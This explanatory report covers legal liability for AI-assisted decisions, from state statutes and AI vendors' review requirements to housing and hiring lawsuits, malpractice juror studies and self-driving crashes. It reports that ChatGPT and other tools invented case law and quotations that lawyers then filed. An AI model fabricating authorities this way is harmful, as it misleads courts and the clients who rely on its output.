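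The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. An employer that gives a software score 30% of the weight in hiring would probably be covered whenever the score changed who got the job, even if an interview counted for more. Software that only summarises or organises information for a person is exempt.

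Unlike California, Colorado has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. The law firm ZwillGen thinks a company might still argue that its software has no material influence on a decision if a reviewer examines every output alongside the underlying information and applies independent judgement. That would be hard to prove if the reviewers mostly agreed with the software, unless they had judged some cases before seeing its output. The attorney general may adopt rules on what counts as material influence, including presumptions, which could make the argument easier or rule it out.

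Colorado mainly uses human review as a remedy. A company must tell people about the software in advance, and after an unfavourable decision it has 30 days to describe the software's role. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the statute defines more strictly than the other laws do. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and understand the software's limits and main factors. The reviewer must not "default to the system output".

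Under that last requirement, automation bias makes a review legally defective, at least on paper. But a company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a lender with thousands of rejected applicants could rely heavily on that limit. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and in most cases must first give the company 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected.

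Colorado's exemptions matter as much as its definition. The state treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to its separate insurance law on algorithms, so the new rules would do little for the water-damage policyholder. The new rules would also do little for drivers like Uber's, because they cover only work that could create an employer–employee relationship and exclude activities related to fraud-prevention technology.

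Under the statute, compliance is no defence to a violation of any other law, and using automated technology does not excuse discrimination. An employer could therefore give every rejected applicant a careful human review and still lose a discrimination case.

### Texas rewards a framework instead of a reviewer

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has applied since January 2026 and prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability under the act if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised risk-management framework, such as the generative AI framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. This safe harbour also covers a company that discovers its violation through testing or outside feedback.

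A Texas employer could let software reject every unsuccessful applicant and still qualify for the safe harbour, provided it looked for problems and followed the framework. A New York City employer can avoid the audit without looking for problems if its managers give something else more weight than the software's output. Texas therefore rewards employers for looking for problems, which is more likely to uncover systematic errors than having managers weigh other factors. However, the safe harbour is of limited value because the act's ban on discrimination covers only intentional discrimination, and the safe harbour does not protect against claims under federal law.

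### When less regulation makes sense

The best argument for these exemptions is that a competent professional can do some of a regulator's work. If a program warns that two drugs interact and links to the official label, a pharmacist can check the warning in seconds. Making its developer go through FDA's process would delay a useful tool and add little safety. The study of Los Angeles court files supports this argument, because law students were more accurate when the software pointed them to the relevant passage. FDA's fourth condition encourages developers to design software that helps users check its output in a similar way.

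An exemption can also change behaviour for the better. *Null Compliance* acknowledges that Local Law 144 may encourage employers to rely less on software, which is good if the software is biased and the managers are not.

In the European experiment on hiring and lending, professionals gave the software little weight but still took on some of its bias. An employer whose staff did the same could honestly claim that other factors counted for more, and Local Law 144 would then require no audit. A small influence on each decision can add up to substantial bias across thousands of applicants, and an audit is the most likely way to discover it.

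Crootof and colleagues object more generally that focusing on the person who makes the final decision lets policymakers appear to act while neglecting the design of the whole system. Under most of these laws, the company is also the first to judge whether it qualifies. A patient can't tell from the absence of FDA clearance whether a developer met the four conditions or merely believed it had, which is another example of null compliance.

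*Null Compliance* proposes to define covered hiring software by its purpose, so that any system that turns an applicant's data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer claimed to use it. This would make violations visible and end disputes over how much weight the employer gave the score. It would also remove the incentive to rely less on the software, and small employers that barely looked at the scores would still have to pay for an audit.

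As a compromise, human review could excuse a company from some duties but not from testing. For example, an employer with trained, independent reviewers might not need to offer applicants an opt-out, but would still have to measure whether its software and reviewers together selected one group far less often than another. These figures would also help show whether the human review justified the exemption.

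## AI vendors that leave the final decision to the customer

A company's contract with an AI supplier may require human review even where no law does. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell customers to have a person review their models' output before using it in decisions about someone's job, loan or medical care. These terms also help the vendors, who can answer a complaint by saying the customer's staff were supposed to check. Suppliers of tenant-screening and hiring software have made a similar argument in court, with mixed results.

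### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026 and requires human review in 11 areas. In law, the requirement covers advice to a person about their rights and documents for them to sign or file. In medicine, it covers diagnosis and any change to a treatment or dose. In finance, it covers tax advice, lending decisions and personal recommendations about particular investments. It also applies when insurers price policies or decide claims, and when employers screen, rank or reject candidates.

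The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, a licence if the law requires one for the work, and the authority to change the recommendation. The review must be meaningful and happen before anyone receives the output as advice or the company acts on it.

Anthropic exempts some favorable decisions from review. An insurer may pay a claim in full without a reviewer, but a reduced payment needs one. The insurer in the water-damage example already sends every refusal to an adjuster, so if it used Anthropic's Claude, it would have to send partial payments too. The exemption doesn't cover loans, jobs or tenancies, so a lender needs a reviewer even to approve a loan. This makes some sense, because approval leaves a borrower who can't repay worse off.

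Anthropic's usage policy is stricter than many hiring laws. If an employer lets Claude choose the finalists, interviewing them doesn't satisfy the policy, because the decisions to reject the other applicants also need review. The policy applies even where the law allows full automation, so a British lender that fully automated its credit decisions with Claude would break its contract.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are shorter and leave more to the customer. They prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, housing, insurance, credit, law and medicine. A separate rule prohibits offering others an AI tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

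| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a decision | Someone qualified in the field, licensed where the law requires it | A human, with no stated qualifications |
| What the review involves | Meaningful review, with authority to change the output | Not defined |
| Favourable decisions | No review needed for some, such as paying a claim in full | No general exception |
| Telling the person affected | The customer must disclose that it used AI | No general duty to disclose AI's part in a decision |
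| Penalty for a breach | A warning, or limited, suspended or terminated access | Loss of access or other penalties, with a right to appeal |

Both companies changed their rules in 2026. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Usage Policy Update*, had limited the review requirement to output that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. The current text applies to anyone who uses Claude for a covered recommendation, so an insurer can't avoid the requirement by showing Claude's output only to its own staff. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* nevertheless describes most of the year's changes as clarifications.

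OpenAI narrowed its rule on professional advice to people who build or offer tools for others. The 2025 version, quoted in Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional, which could be read to cover a tenant asking ChatGPT about her own lease.

### What the contracts leave out

Neither policy sets a minimum review time or a catch rate, or requires customers to seed errors, keep a decision log or publish their override rate. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor how people use their models, but this monitoring will rarely show whether an adjuster opened the plumber's invoice before the refusal went out. An insurer whose staff approved 300 refusals an hour could probably continue until an employee or a customer complained.

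Anthropic also exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. This is practical because few firms would pay an expert to check every summary. But if Claude's summary of an insurance claim omits a burst joint and the adjuster reads only the summary, the omission can determine whether the claim is paid. The policy also exempts a model that applies a fixed rule without exercising judgement about the individual. A system like Cigna's PxDx, which checks two codes against a list, might well qualify, although a judge has found that doctors who merely approve its output may be breaking California law.

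The vendor can cut off a customer that breaks the rules. That would be a serious penalty for an insurer whose claims process runs on Claude, but the vendor would lose a paying customer, and the policyholder would get nothing. Neither policy offers compensation to someone who lost money because a review never took place.

AI vendors use their terms to allocate responsibility. Anthropic's policy makes the qualified person responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of the result, but the law determines whether that person is personally liable. ConductAtlas' *Output Accuracy Disclaimer and No Professional Advice*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms, summarises OpenAI's business terms as a warning against relying on its output for medical, legal or financial decisions without consulting a professional. Baker Donelson, a law firm, reads OpenAI's 2025 changes as an attempt to limit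 liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as a way for AI companies to shift the burden to users.

A contract can settle a dispute between a vendor and its customer. But a rejected tenant or job applicant usually has no contract with the vendor, so a court has to decide under general law whether the vendor is responsible. The best-developed cases involve software built for one kind of decision.

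### SafeRent: a landlord that said it could not overrule the score

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment with a housing voucher that covered about 69% of her rent. The property manager, Metropolitan, rejected her because of her SafeRent Score, a number from 200 to 800 meant to predict how well a tenant will perform. The score was based on credit history, unpaid debts and evictions, but did not account for the voucher. Louis offered references from a landlord and an employer. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result.

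The landlord blamed the score that SafeRent calculated. When Louis and others sued, SafeRent said that it was not a landlord and had no authority to make housing decisions.

Judge Angel Kelley rejected the argument in July 2023 in the *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023). The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race or national origin. Kelley found that these words concern an action's consequences and are not limited to whoever makes the final decision. The U.S. Department of Justice had also argued in *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* that the act covers screening companies.

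Kelley had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true. The plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent advertised its score as a way to "automate human judgment" and kept its method secret, even from landlords. They also alleged that landlords chose a minimum score and received a result of accept, decline or accept with conditions. Kelley wrote that, on those facts, SafeRent could be said to control the decision.

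Another housing provider rejected a second plaintiff, Monica Douglas, after a SafeRent screening, but approved her when she appealed with help from an advocacy group. Its staff evidently could overrule the software, so SafeRent's control over decisions may have varied from one landlord to the next. The company could have argued this at trial.

SafeRent settled for $2.2 million before trial, according to Law360's case page *Louis et al v. SAFERENT SOLUTIONS, LLC et al*, so no court decided whether its score discriminated. In November 2024 the judge awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers a fee of nearly $1.1 million. Fortune (2024) reported that the settlement bars SafeRent from showing its score in certain cases, including for applicants who use housing vouchers. This goes further than asking landlords to review low scores more carefully, because landlords can't rely on a score they never see.

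### CoreLogic: a landlord that chose the settings

SafeRent won a similar case under its old name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. This one concerned CrimSAFE, a product that searches for criminal records.

Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had a serious brain injury, to move into her building in Connecticut. In April 2016 the property manager, WinnResidential, rejected him after CrimSAFE reported "Record(s) Found". The record was a pending shoplifting charge, which Pennsylvania later withdrew. WinnResidential let him move in 14 months later, after Arroyo had taken the company to the state's human rights commission. According to *Connecticut Fair Housing Center, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, an account by her lawyers at Cohen Milstein, he spent about a year longer in a nursing home than he needed to.

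Arroyo sued CoreLogic in 2018, arguing that screening by criminal record disproportionately excluded Hispanic applicants. In 2019, the Connecticut court refused to dismiss the case, partly because CoreLogic had advertised its expertise in screening tenants. After a ten-day trial, the court rejected the housing claims in July 2023, finding that the landlord, not CoreLogic, had made the housing unavailable. Six days later, Kelley ruled against CoreLogic in Massachusetts.

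In February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that result in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* but corrected the reasoning. The judges agreed with Kelley that the Fair Housing Act exempts no type of company, so a vendor can be liable without making the final decision. But a plaintiff must still prove that the vendor directly caused the harm, not just that the vendor could have foreseen it. WinnResidential had made several choices of its own after CoreLogic supplied the software and before Mikhail was rejected.

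| | SafeRent Score, as the plaintiffs alleged | CrimSAFE, as the court found at trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the landlord chose | The minimum score | Which offences counted, how old they could be, and who saw the full report |
| What the vendor controlled | The entire scoring method | The database and its categories of crime |
| Whether the landlord could see the basis | No | Yes, unless it restricted its own staff's access |
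| Whether the landlord could overrule the result | Metropolitan said it could not | Yes |

CrimSAFE's report also included a message instructing the landlord to "verify the applicability of these records" and follow its own screening policy. The court counted that message in CoreLogic's favour, even though WinnResidential's leasing agent ignored it. The agent could not have verified much, because WinnResidential hid the details from on-site staff for fear that leasing commissions would influence them. In the human rights case, WinnResidential denied knowing the facts behind such criminal-record findings and cited its "trust" in CoreLogic's reports.

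Arroyo argued that the landlord had therefore acted as a mere conduit for CoreLogic. Under a similar rule in American employment law, an employer can be liable if a biased supervisor gets someone fired by giving false complaints to the manager who decides. The Second Circuit refused to apply that rule because the screening policy was the landlord's own and CoreLogic had supplied accurate information.

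The judges treated WinnResidential as a single decision-maker. Its executives had exercised their judgement when they chose the settings, though it seems nobody with access to the record considered Mikhail's case before the rejection. In the Foodinho case, Italy's regulator concluded that setting a system's parameters does not count as human involvement in an individual decision. The two rulings concern different questions, since a landlord can be responsible for a decision that none of its employees really examined. But they show that a vendor can successfully blame its customer's decision even when no meaningful human review took place.

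The ruling moves the risk to the customer, and Arroyo did settle with WinnResidential. Her position against CoreLogic was much weaker. The trial court had found the company liable under a separate credit-reporting law for how it handled her request for Mikhail's file, but the appeal court reversed that finding too.

### Workday: software as the employer's agent

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who says its AI screened him out because of his race, age and disability, sued the company in California in 2023. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains his theory that Workday acted as the employers' "agent". He has never claimed that Workday was his prospective employer.

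Workday argues that it supplies software and its customers do the hiring. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that those customers had delegated to Workday a task traditionally done by employers, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that her decision relied heavily on how much Workday's AI automated and how much authority it had.

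The agency theory fits hiring because an employer that lets software remove applicants before a manager sees them has delegated those rejections. CoreLogic could point to a landlord that had set the criteria for each rejection. Workday would have to show that its customers kept similar control over who was screened out, and no trial has yet tested the evidence on that.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. The group may include millions of people. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, four other plaintiffs say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected without an interview.

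The certification is preliminary. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Workday can still argue, once the two sides have exchanged evidence, that these applicants are too different to sue together. Human review could help Workday make that argument. If recruiters at one company read every application while those at another never looked below the software's top 50, Workday could say that no single practice explains all the rejections.

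Much of what Workday argued in 2026 had little to do with who makes the final decision. In January, according to HR Dive, it argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages older people. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Lin refused to dismiss the age claims, but they could still fail if a higher court agreed with Workday, even if Workday was the employers' agent. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing sums up the effect of the 6 March order as "not much, carry on" and thinks commentators made too much of it.

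Workday also argued that California's civil rights law did not apply to it. The judge called that argument "odd" for a company based in California and said the argument might expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

In the latest reported ruling, from June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). The lawsuit includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to Sunil's *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminated or whether the company was in fact the employers' agent.

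The theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent does little to protect those customers. An employer that delegates screening generally remains responsible for its own hiring, so the theory lets applicants sue the vendor as well as the employer. Giving interviewers' judgments more weight than the software's output may exempt an employer from New York City's bias audit, but it isn't a defense to a discrimination claim from an applicant who never got an interview.

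### Earnest: when staff discretion adds to the risk

A customer that keeps people involved in the decision can weaken its legal position if it gives them discretion without rules. The Massachusetts attorney general's settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, shows why regulators care how people use that discretion. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million over its use of AI models in lending.

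The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for discriminatory effects. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Until 2023, a rule also automatically rejected applicants who had neither U.S. citizenship nor a green card.

The state alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by people. A model trained that way can learn the habits of the staff whose decisions it copies and apply them to every applicant. Earnest settled without a court ruling, so the allegations remain unproven, but it agreed to test its models and keep written policies on their use.

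Overrides create a similar risk. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and its model approves 600 from each. Underwriters then review the rejections and approve another 60 people from the first group and 20 from the second. The final approval rates are 66% and 62%, and the gap comes entirely from the underwriters' overrides.

The lender may have a good explanation. For example, more applicants in the first group may have sent in proof of a new job. If the underwriters recorded that reason, and a written rule required them to accept such proof from anyone, the lender can show that it treated both groups alike. If the file contains only "approved by underwriter", the lender has to reconstruct 80 decisions from memory. The lender may also build the gap into its software if it later retrains its model on those approvals.

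Banning overrides would remove this risk, but also the benefit of having an expert. A better approach is to state when staff may override, require a short reason each time, and compare the results across groups every few months. The bankers in the European lending experiment favoured German applicants even without AI, so a lender has reason to check its staff as well as its software.

### When the customer's decision protects the vendor

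CoreLogic is the only vendor in these cases that has won by arguing that its customer made the decision. It had evidence that the landlord chose the criteria, could see the underlying records and was free to approve the applicant. CoreLogic did not argue that the landlord's staff had done a careful review, and there was little sign that they had. CoreLogic took nearly eight years to win, and the ruling binds only federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont.

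Vendors have had little success getting cases dismissed early by arguing that the customer makes the final decision. The argument failed for CoreLogic in 2019, SafeRent in 2023 and Workday in 2024 because the plaintiffs in each case plausibly alleged that the software did much of the deciding. Vendors invite such allegations when they advertise that their product replaces human judgement, which contradicts their claim in court that people make the decisions.

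Anthropic and OpenAI are in a somewhat different position because they sell general-purpose models. The customer writes the instructions, chooses the documents and decides what to do with the answer, much as WinnResidential configured CrimSAFE. The requirement to review output could serve the same purpose in court as CrimSAFE's message to verify the records. But customers can't inspect how a model weighs the facts about an applicant, as with the SafeRent Score. An employer that asks Claude to rank 1,000 résumés by "fit" lets the model choose most of the criteria. If the employer instead specifies the qualifications and has the model cite the résumé line that shows each one, it makes much more of the decision itself and keeps more of the liability.

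## Who is blamed when the expert misses the error: lawyers, radiologists and safety drivers

AI vendors' terms make someone at the customer company responsible for checking the output, and if that person misses an error, they may take all the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) describes this pattern in accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and a "moral crumple zone" is a person who similarly protects the technology by taking the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A newspaper column by Naughton, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term to the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

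Whether the description fits a case depends on whether the reviewer could realistically have prevented the failure, and whether blaming the reviewer let someone else avoid blame. The answers differ a lot between professions.

### Why a lawyer's signature carries a duty to check

Under Rule 11 of the American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the law supports its arguments. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles corporate disputes, has a similar rule. In a July 2026 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a judge of that court explained that lawyers cannot delegate this duty and do not meet it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". Judges and opponents rely on the certificate because disproving an invented precedent can take them far longer than the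 software took to generate it.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. A passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart, and one of his lawyers asked ChatGPT for precedents, which it made up. A colleague signed the brief without reading any of the cases, and both lawyers stood by the cases after the airline said it could not find them. The judge found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000.

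Many similar cases have followed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions that discuss invented material, listed 1,455 cases by May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal-data company Vaquill. Some of these decisions only gave warnings, so the total is not a count of sanctions. In 885 of the American cases, the people responsible were representing themselves and had no professional to check the output.

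Vaquill counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of them. The median sum is $3,000 among entries that give one. Nobody knows how many filings now involve AI, so the increase does not prove that lawyers have become more careless.

### When the firm pays as well as the signer

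Courts have disagreed about whether to punish the firm too. A New York court imposed $10,500 in sanctions on a lawyer and his firm (Loudon, 2026, *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*). In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, a federal appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. But an Alabama bankruptcy judge reprimanded a former Gordon Rees lawyer without sanctioning the firm (Krebs, 2025, *Ex-Gordon Rees Atty Reprimanded For Mistakes Blamed On AI*).

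Each person who signs a document remains responsible for checking it, even when several people sign. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for the company Lexos had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated authorities, which nobody had checked.

The Delaware case is the clearest example of a firm escaping blame when its lawyer did not. A partner at Richards, Layton & Finger who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee signed the brief. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* recounts that he was leading a pilot of an AI search tool and used it to help draft and condense the brief. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, and he filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

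The other side then pointed out fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The partner's "corrected" brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In his first letter to the court, he attributed the errors to an oversight in the paralegal's check, but he later accepted full responsibility.

Under the court's rule, a firm shares responsibility for its partners' violations unless exceptional circumstances exist. Will ordered the firm to produce its AI policies and explain how it had communicated them. The firm had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output since July 2025, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. In November 2026, Will accepted these safeguards as exceptional circumstances. He did not sanction the firm but ordered the partner to pay $2,500 himself.

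The firm therefore benefited from a review policy that its own AI specialist had not followed. Uber's written protocols did not help it in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, because that court had to decide whether people had really made the decisions. Will was instead deciding whether the firm deserved punishment, and a firm can take reasonable care even if one partner does not. This protection is narrow, because if the brief had caused the client to lose the case, the client could ordinarily have sued the firm for its partner's negligence, regardless of the firm's training records.

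These lawyers are poor examples of a moral crumple zone because they chose to use the software and could have read the cited cases. The rule against delegation also stops them from passing the blame to a junior. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern for invented citations in 2023 was suspended.

Software makers mostly escape blame in these cases because Rule 11 governs the people who file documents. In one 2026 appeal, the lawyer had used a research tool made for lawyers, and the court said the risk of errors remained even with products from trusted suppliers. Putting the duty on the lawyer seems right, because a lawyer can check a citation much more easily than a developer can guarantee that a language model will never invent one.

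### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with the AI

The image a radiologist reads may be ambiguous, and the radiologist can't look up the answer as a lawyer can look up a case. By the time of a lawsuit, everyone knows what the image showed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Michael Bernstein, on how potential jurors judge a radiologist in this position.

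The 1,334 participants, all American adults, read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. There were five versions of the story, which varied whether the radiologist used AI and what the AI found. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports these shares of participants who held the radiologist liable:

| Missed finding | AI missed it too | AI flagged it |
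|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Bernstein said a radiologist who misses something the AI correctly found could be worse off than one who misses it without AI.

When participants learned that half of the AI's alerts were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that knowing the AI's error rates made participants more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with it.

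It is reasonable for jurors to consider an AI's error rate when they judge a radiologist who dismissed its alert. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 50 alerts, and 49 are false alarms but one is a real bleed. Only the patient with the bleed sues, so the jury hears about the one alert that was right. Knowing the AI's error rate helps the jury take the other 49 into account. A hospital that measures how its AI performs can therefore give its radiologists useful evidence, although the evidence would hurt them if the AI were rarely wrong.

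Without such evidence, radiologists who worry about lawsuits have a reason to accept doubtful alerts. This may partly explain why radiologists in the large study of blood-clot scans rejected fewer of them over time.

### The same treatment looks better if the AI recommended it

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found a similar incentive in treatment decisions. They analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' answers mattered because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while lay jurors decide in American courts.

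Each participant read about a cancer patient who suffered harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected that advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The American averages were:

| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
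|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Each row of the table compares doctors who gave the same dose. In both rows, the doctor's decision scored 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended it, so an expert who overrules the software loses some protection even when giving the standard treatment. The effect is small, and the average score stayed above the midpoint of the scale in all four versions. German physicians also rated the doctor lower for rejecting a standard dose than for accepting it (5.31 against 6.03).

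The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment from March 2020, so the pattern has held through several years of rapid change in AI.

How the doctor uses the AI also matters. Bernstein's team later presented the missed brain bleed to two groups totaling nearly 300 mock jurors, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. With about 150 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be 11 to 33 percentage points.

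A second look takes time, and it didn't help the patient in this story because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. A hospital might therefore adopt double review because it impresses juries, yet see little improvement in its diagnoses, as the heart-sound experiment suggests. To find out, it would have to measure the share of errors caught with and without double review.

Mock juries have serious limits as evidence of what courts will do. The participants read a short summary and did not hear days of testimony from opposing experts or deliberate with 11 other jurors. The percentages are individual opinions, so a figure of 73% does not mean that the patient would win 73% of trials. Many malpractice claims are settled or dismissed before reaching a jury. The figures may also become outdated, since Bernstein told Penn State that people's perceptions of AI are changing quickly.

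These results concern only the radiologist, which is the more important gap for Elish's idea. They show that an AI's correct alert can increase the blame on the person who dismissed it, but not whether jurors would have blamed the hospital or the AI's developer instead if they could have divided responsibility among all three.

### The Uber crash and the Tesla verdict

In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was streaming a television show.

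The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking in self-driving mode and had cut the crew from two people to one. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor.

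Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime. They charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge" in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. People's attention drifts when they watch a machine that nearly always works. On this view, Uber gave one person a task that people cannot reliably do, and the law punished that person for a predictable failure.

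Uber's safety driver had no say in how the car recognised pedestrians or in the size of the crew, but did have control over the phone. A driver who had been watching the road would probably have had time to brake. Uber paid a settlement, but no jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's, and the driver's conviction was the only public finding of guilt.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury in Miami divided the fault between Tesla and the driver. In 2019 a Tesla owner in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that only the driver was to blame, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that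 Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The driver had already settled. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

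Both drivers were distracted by a phone while a car largely drove itself. Their cases ended differently in part because prosecutors must prove that a particular person or company committed a crime, whereas a civil jury can divide fault by percentage. *Benavides* is the more relevant warning for a company that relies on human reviewers, because the jury found the driver supervising the car twice as much at fault as Tesla, and Tesla still owed about $243 million.

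The Tesla driver was a customer, so the jury could separate his share of the fault from Tesla's. A company that employs its reviewer would usually have to pay both shares.

### Moving liability to the designers

Proposals to stop reviewers from taking the blame differ on who should take it instead. Tschider would place it on the "humans outside the loop" who choose an AI system's data, design and test the system, and govern its use. Under the proposed statute, a regulator would set duties for that work, and injured people could sue to enforce them.

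Tschider's reason is that existing law gives developers several ways to avoid paying. They can limit their liability by contract or argue that the user was negligent, and every added human supervisor gives them someone else to accuse. The negligence argument is especially strong when the injured person was the supervisor. Suppose an insulin pump uses AI to set doses and comes with instructions for the patient to monitor them. In most American states, a patient who didn't monitor them would recover less money. In a minority, a patient who was even slightly at fault could recover nothing.

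The proposal suits the Uber crash, where a court applying it would examine why the engineers disabled the emergency brakes and why managers removed the second crew member. It suits the invented citations much less well, because lawyers would have less reason to read the cases they cite if the developer had to pay whenever a brief contained a false precedent.

### What the Learned Hand formula would require

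Htin would keep the ordinary law of negligence but specify what reasonable care means. The starting point is a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm times the size of the loss:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose 3% of an insurer's proposed refusals are wrong and each wrongful refusal costs the policyholder $4,000. The expected loss is 0.03 × $4,000, or $120 per refusal. If a six-minute review costs $10 and catches 70% of the errors, it prevents $84 of that expected loss, so an insurer that skips the review is negligent.

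Now suppose the insurer has reviewers, but their screens omit the source documents, so they catch only 40% of the errors. Adding the documents would cost $2 per refusal, raise the catch rate to 70% and prevent another $36 of loss. The insurer is therefore negligent for leaving them out, even though a licensed adjuster signed every refusal. The strength of Htin's approach is that it treats the design of the checkpoint as the precaution, so merely having a reviewer doesn't count in the company's favor.

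Htin would require deployers to design reviews around what people can do, for example by showing when the model is unsure and training staff on its typical failures. Developers would have to show that they had built a system people can oversee. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer proved it had followed a recognised standard, such as the US government's framework for managing AI risks. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system after release and report serious failures to a central database.

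Htin argues that the formula fails when AI detects tumours that doctors cannot see, because the burden of verifying its output is then practically infinite. That goes too far, because a doctor who cannot confirm the finding on the image could order another scan or a biopsy, whose costs are known. The probability in the formula is often harder to obtain, unless the company has seeded errors or re-examined old cases. Htin's reporting database would help, although it would miss errors that nobody noticed.

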